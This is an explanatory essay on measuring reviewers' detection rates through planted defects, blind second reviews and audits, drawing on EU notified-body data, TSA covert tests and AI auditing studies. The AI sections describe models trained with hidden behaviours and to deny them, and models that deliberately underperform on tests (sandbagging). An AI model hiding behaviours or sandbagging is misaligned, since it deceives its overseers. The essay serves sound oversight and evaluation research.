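### The European survey of certification bodies

In the European Union, most medical devices that need an outside check get it from a "notified body", an organisation that the manufacturer pays to certify its products. The European Commission commissions a survey of these bodies every two months. All 53 answered the latest published round, which is reported in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The table covers the 52 bodies that work under the main device regulation.

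| Totals up to 28 February 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Applications | 31,902 |
| Refused | 989 (3.1% of applications) |
| Contracts signed between body and manufacturer | 20,698 |
| Applications that led to a contract within two months | 65% of those with a contract time |
| Applications that took more than six months to reach a contract | 6% of those with a contract time |
| Bodies that usually take over a year from contract to a certificate covering a product | 92% of the 39 that have issued one |
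| Bodies that find more than half of submissions complete on arrival | 14 of 52 |

The survey provides more data than most regimes publish, but not enough to calculate a pass rate. The applications include pending cases, withdrawn ones and more than 9,000 requests to change existing certificates, and the survey doesn't count withdrawals separately. Dividing certificates by applications wouldn't give a pass rate either, because one application can lead to several certificates.

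The bodies gave 524 reasons for 989 refusals, so at least 465 refusals have no stated reason. Of the reasons given, 79% were administrative, such as a device outside the body's remit (30%) or an incomplete application (25%). The remaining 21% were labelled "other", a category that combines unresolved faults with clients who cancelled or stopped replying. An outsider therefore can't tell how often a body examined a device and found it inadequate.

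Definitions also need to stay fixed. The total number of refusals since the start of the regime fell from 1,157 in August 2025 to 918 in October, but a running total can fall only if the counting rules change. The Austrian National Public Health Institute noted in its December 2025 results that some bodies had changed their rules. One reviewer can also account for most of a total. For diagnostic tests such as blood tests, which have their own regulation, a single body reported 127 of the 145 refusals.

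In June 2025 the Austrian National Public Health Institute also asked the bodies how much of the time between contract and certificate they and the manufacturer each had the file. On average, the bodies estimated 44% for themselves and 56% for the manufacturer, but estimates of their own share ranged from 20% to 90%. By December, 48 of 52 bodies said that manufacturers had asked to postpone submitting their technical documents. The bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers for delays, so dated records of each handover would be better evidence than estimates.

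### Planting known defects at airports

None of these figures measures the detection rate. The most direct way to measure it is to plant a known defect in a product, send the product to a reviewer without disclosing the defect, and see whether the reviewer finds it.

In the best-known example, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and fake explosives through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints at American airports in 2015. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts despite having no special training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. ABC News reported that one auditor set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

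The screeners' detection rate was therefore 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12%. A source quoted by Fortune (2017) said the failure rate in another round two years later was "in the ballpark" of 80%. Screening may have improved, or the later tests may have been easier. Comparing years requires repeating some of the same tests.

When outside contractors took over the testing at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran it. Zenko suggests that screeners may have done better on the local tests because they knew the testers, spotted them as government employees or received a tip-off. TSA headquarters also did not require local managers to fix the weaknesses that the tests revealed, and did not track whether they had.

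### Hidden flaws in AI models

Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers and human teams in the same way. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They then made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of age or underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions and not knowing which had a planted flaw.

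Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always gave the same result, so this amounts to 23 of 24 models, or 96%, with an interval from 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest of the reversed effects. However, it reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a predefined test, though most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result may not apply to unexpected kinds.

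Flaws in general-purpose language models are harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of one model, such as inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

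The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another AI to write varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The training method mattered at least as much. The average success rate across the tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A reviewer's detection rate therefore means little without a description of the defects and how the tester planted them.

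That experiment could not measure false alarms because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which false alarms were the main problem. A team had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests of ability. The team classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two flawed models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

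Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. Finding one of two flawed models gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 1% to 99%.

### How many defects a test needs

If a tester plants 20 defects and the reviewer finds 16, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the tester plants more defects.

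| Defects planted | Defects found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Even 20 defects can make a pass rate much more useful. If r is the refusal rate in a single round of review, the pass-rate identity rearranges to

b = (r − f) / (d − f),

where b is the share of applications that are unsafe, d the detection rate and f the false refusal rate. For the careful reviewer in the pass-rate example, 2.3% of approved products were unsafe. If that reviewer's detection rate of 80% came from a test with 20 defects, the unsafe share would be 7.3% at one end of the interval and 0.5% at the other. That range is wide, but the pass rate alone gives no range at all.

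The extra work is a serious obstacle, since twenty complete fake submissions would double the workload of a regulator that reviews 20 models a year. A tester could reduce that work by altering single items, such as a test log, or by planting several defects in one model, although a reviewer who finds one defect will probably look harder for others. Fake submissions are also hard to disguise, because reviewers in a small industry know which models to expect. A cooperating company could submit altered copies along with its real model, and the regulator could tell its staff that some submissions contain planted defects without saying which.

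A tester can plant only the kinds of defect that someone has thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a system that runs AI agents, checks that system's audit against 15 real incidents. The audit, as it stood before each incident, would have fully prevented none of them, and 12 involved a kind of failure the audit did not cover. After the developers repaired weaknesses exposed by earlier test runs, the same defences scored 16 out of 16 against planted faults. This is only one system, but it suggests that a high score on familiar defects overstates how well a reviewer would handle new ones. Testers should add new kinds of defect every year and report those results separately.

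### Second reviews and random audits

In a blind second review, another team decides the same application without seeing the first team's decision. This doesn't require planted defects. The careful reviewer and the random one in the pass-rate example both refuse 12.5% of applications. A second careful reviewer working independently would also refuse 53% of the applications the first careful reviewer refused, while a second random reviewer would refuse only 12.5% of those the first random reviewer refused.

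The overall agreement rate would distinguish careful reviewers from random ones much less clearly, because both kinds approve most applications. Two careful reviewers would agree 88% of the time, and two random ones 78%. Regulators should therefore publish agreement on refusals and serious revision requests. Even two teams that agree often may overlook the same faults if they have the same training.

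In a random audit, an auditor re-examines approved products with access to evidence the reviewer did not see. The audit of surveillance applications showed how much this can reveal. If an auditor finds no substandard products among 60 chosen at random, probably fewer than 5% of approved products are substandard. Auditors may also want to examine suspicious cases, but they should report those separately.

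### Letting disagreements decide how much checking is enough

The number of disagreements could also determine how closely people supervise an AI system after approval. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

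These stages depend on the number of patients, whereas a stricter rule would loosen the checks only if doctors rarely disagreed with the AI. Suppose the state wanted 95% confidence that doctors would change fewer than 5% of prescriptions. Doctors could then change at most one of the first 100, because one change gives an upper confidence limit of 4.7% and two give 6.2%. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass this test only 40% of the time, so if an AI failed, it would make sense to extend the stage to collect more cases.

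The rule should also work in reverse, so that a cluster of disagreements brings back full review. If the weekly sample contained 20 prescriptions and the share of bad ones rose to 5%, reviewers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one bad prescription that week and an 87% chance within two weeks.

The count of disagreements is reliable only if doctors check the prescriptions carefully. After approving hundreds of sound ones, a doctor may start to approve them without reading, and the disagreement rate will fall even if the AI gets worse. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, which the system would block before they reached a patient, would show whether the doctor was still checking. The FAA could use a similar rule for delegated review, giving a manufacturer's staff more of the work only while blind repeat checks agreed with the staff's findings.

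### Objections

Publishing refusals could lead to quotas. A regulator that wants to look strict could refuse sound applications over a missing page and approve them a week later. Publishing graded requests and dated resubmissions would expose this. A target for the detection rate is harder to meet dishonestly, as long as the test includes clean products, because a reviewer who refuses 80% of products regardless of defects would find about 80% of the planted defects but also refuse about 80% of the clean products.

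The small number of frontier models is a more serious problem. If a regulator refuses 3 of 20 models, the 95% interval for its underlying refusal rate runs from 3% to 38%, so a change from one year to the next will usually be indistinguishable from chance. Pooling several years helps, though models and standards change over that time. Other measures draw on more data, since a regulator can make dozens of revision requests about one model, and Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test cases from a single model. Because there are so few decisions, the regulator could also publish a paragraph on each one.

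Yearly totals reveal little about how a model works, though companies may object that publishing them would expose trade secrets. The European survey gives totals without naming any manufacturer. In a small industry, rivals could still sometimes guess whose model a regulator refused. That harms the company, but customers have a legitimate interest in knowing which model was refused.

Publishing security test results calls for more caution, because an attacker who learns that screening often misses one type of weapon can choose to carry it. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report by Congress's audit office, leaves out the results of the TSA's covert tests for this kind of reason. But too much secrecy can keep weaknesses from being fixed. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes the latest airport tests, which the inspector general reported on in November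 2025. The department limited a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Nearly five months later, the TSA had still not sent the required response.

A reasonable compromise would be to give the details immediately to the people who can fix the weakness, and publish the overall detection rate after they have had time to fix it. The numbers of applications, withdrawals and staff hours can be published immediately because they would not help an attacker.

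### A sample disclosure

Suppose a regulator called the Model Safety Office receives 20 models in a year and has 60 days of its own time to decide each one. Three months after the year ends, it publishes this table.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Models submitted | 20 |
| Approved unchanged | 6 |
| Approved with changes | 9 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 2 |
| Pending | 2 |
| Revision requests | 45: 8 changed the model or its safeguards, 14 led to new tests, 5 narrowed the terms, 18 concerned paperwork |
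| Office's own time for the 16 decisions | 2 within 20 days, 5 in 21–40 days, 3 in 41–55 days, 6 in 56–60 days |
| Applicant's time | Median 25 days, longest 140 |
| Staff time | Median 1,900 hours per model |
| Tests that the office ran itself | 30% |
| Planted defects found | 16 of 20: 11 of 12 familiar kinds, 5 of 8 new kinds |
| Clean copies wrongly flagged | 1 of 10 |
| Blind second reviews | 8 models: both teams demanded a serious change in 4, neither in 3, only the second team in 1 |
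| Random audit of last year's 16 approvals | 5 examined, none below the standard |
| Serious incidents from faults present at approval, last year's models | 2, both among the 5 models approved in the last five days allowed |

The office approved 15 of the 16 models it decided on (94%), but other figures suggest it was not a rubber stamp. Of the 18 models with an outcome, the office approved only 6 unchanged, and 27 of its 45 requests concerned more than paperwork. The second reviews also support this conclusion. The two teams agreed on 7 of 8 models about whether to demand a serious change. Teams that made such demands at random, but as often as these two did, would agree on at least 7 only about 4% of the time.

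The planted defects allow a rough estimate of how many real faults the office missed. If the eight changes to models or safeguards each corrected a real fault, and the office finds 80% of such faults, there were about ten in total and it missed two. The interval for the detection rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the number missed could be between zero or one and about six. It could be higher if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. The office's weaker result on new kinds of defect suggests they may be, although with only 20 defects a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

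The clean audit does not rule out several faulty approvals. If 6 of last year's 16 approved models had been below the standard, a random sample of five would have missed all of them about 6% of the time. The two incidents are firmer evidence, and they indicate that the office approves some faulty models. Both involved models approved just before the deadline, which would happen about 8% of the time if timing made no difference. This year the office also made 6 of its 16 decisions in the last five days before the deadline, so an outsider should ask what happened in those reviews and watch those models most closely.

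The table does not show whether the standard is high enough. The office could help readers judge this by publishing each planted defect once it stops using it. Readers could then see what the office counts as a serious fault. They could also see which dangers its reviewers had not been tested on, because those would never appear on the list.
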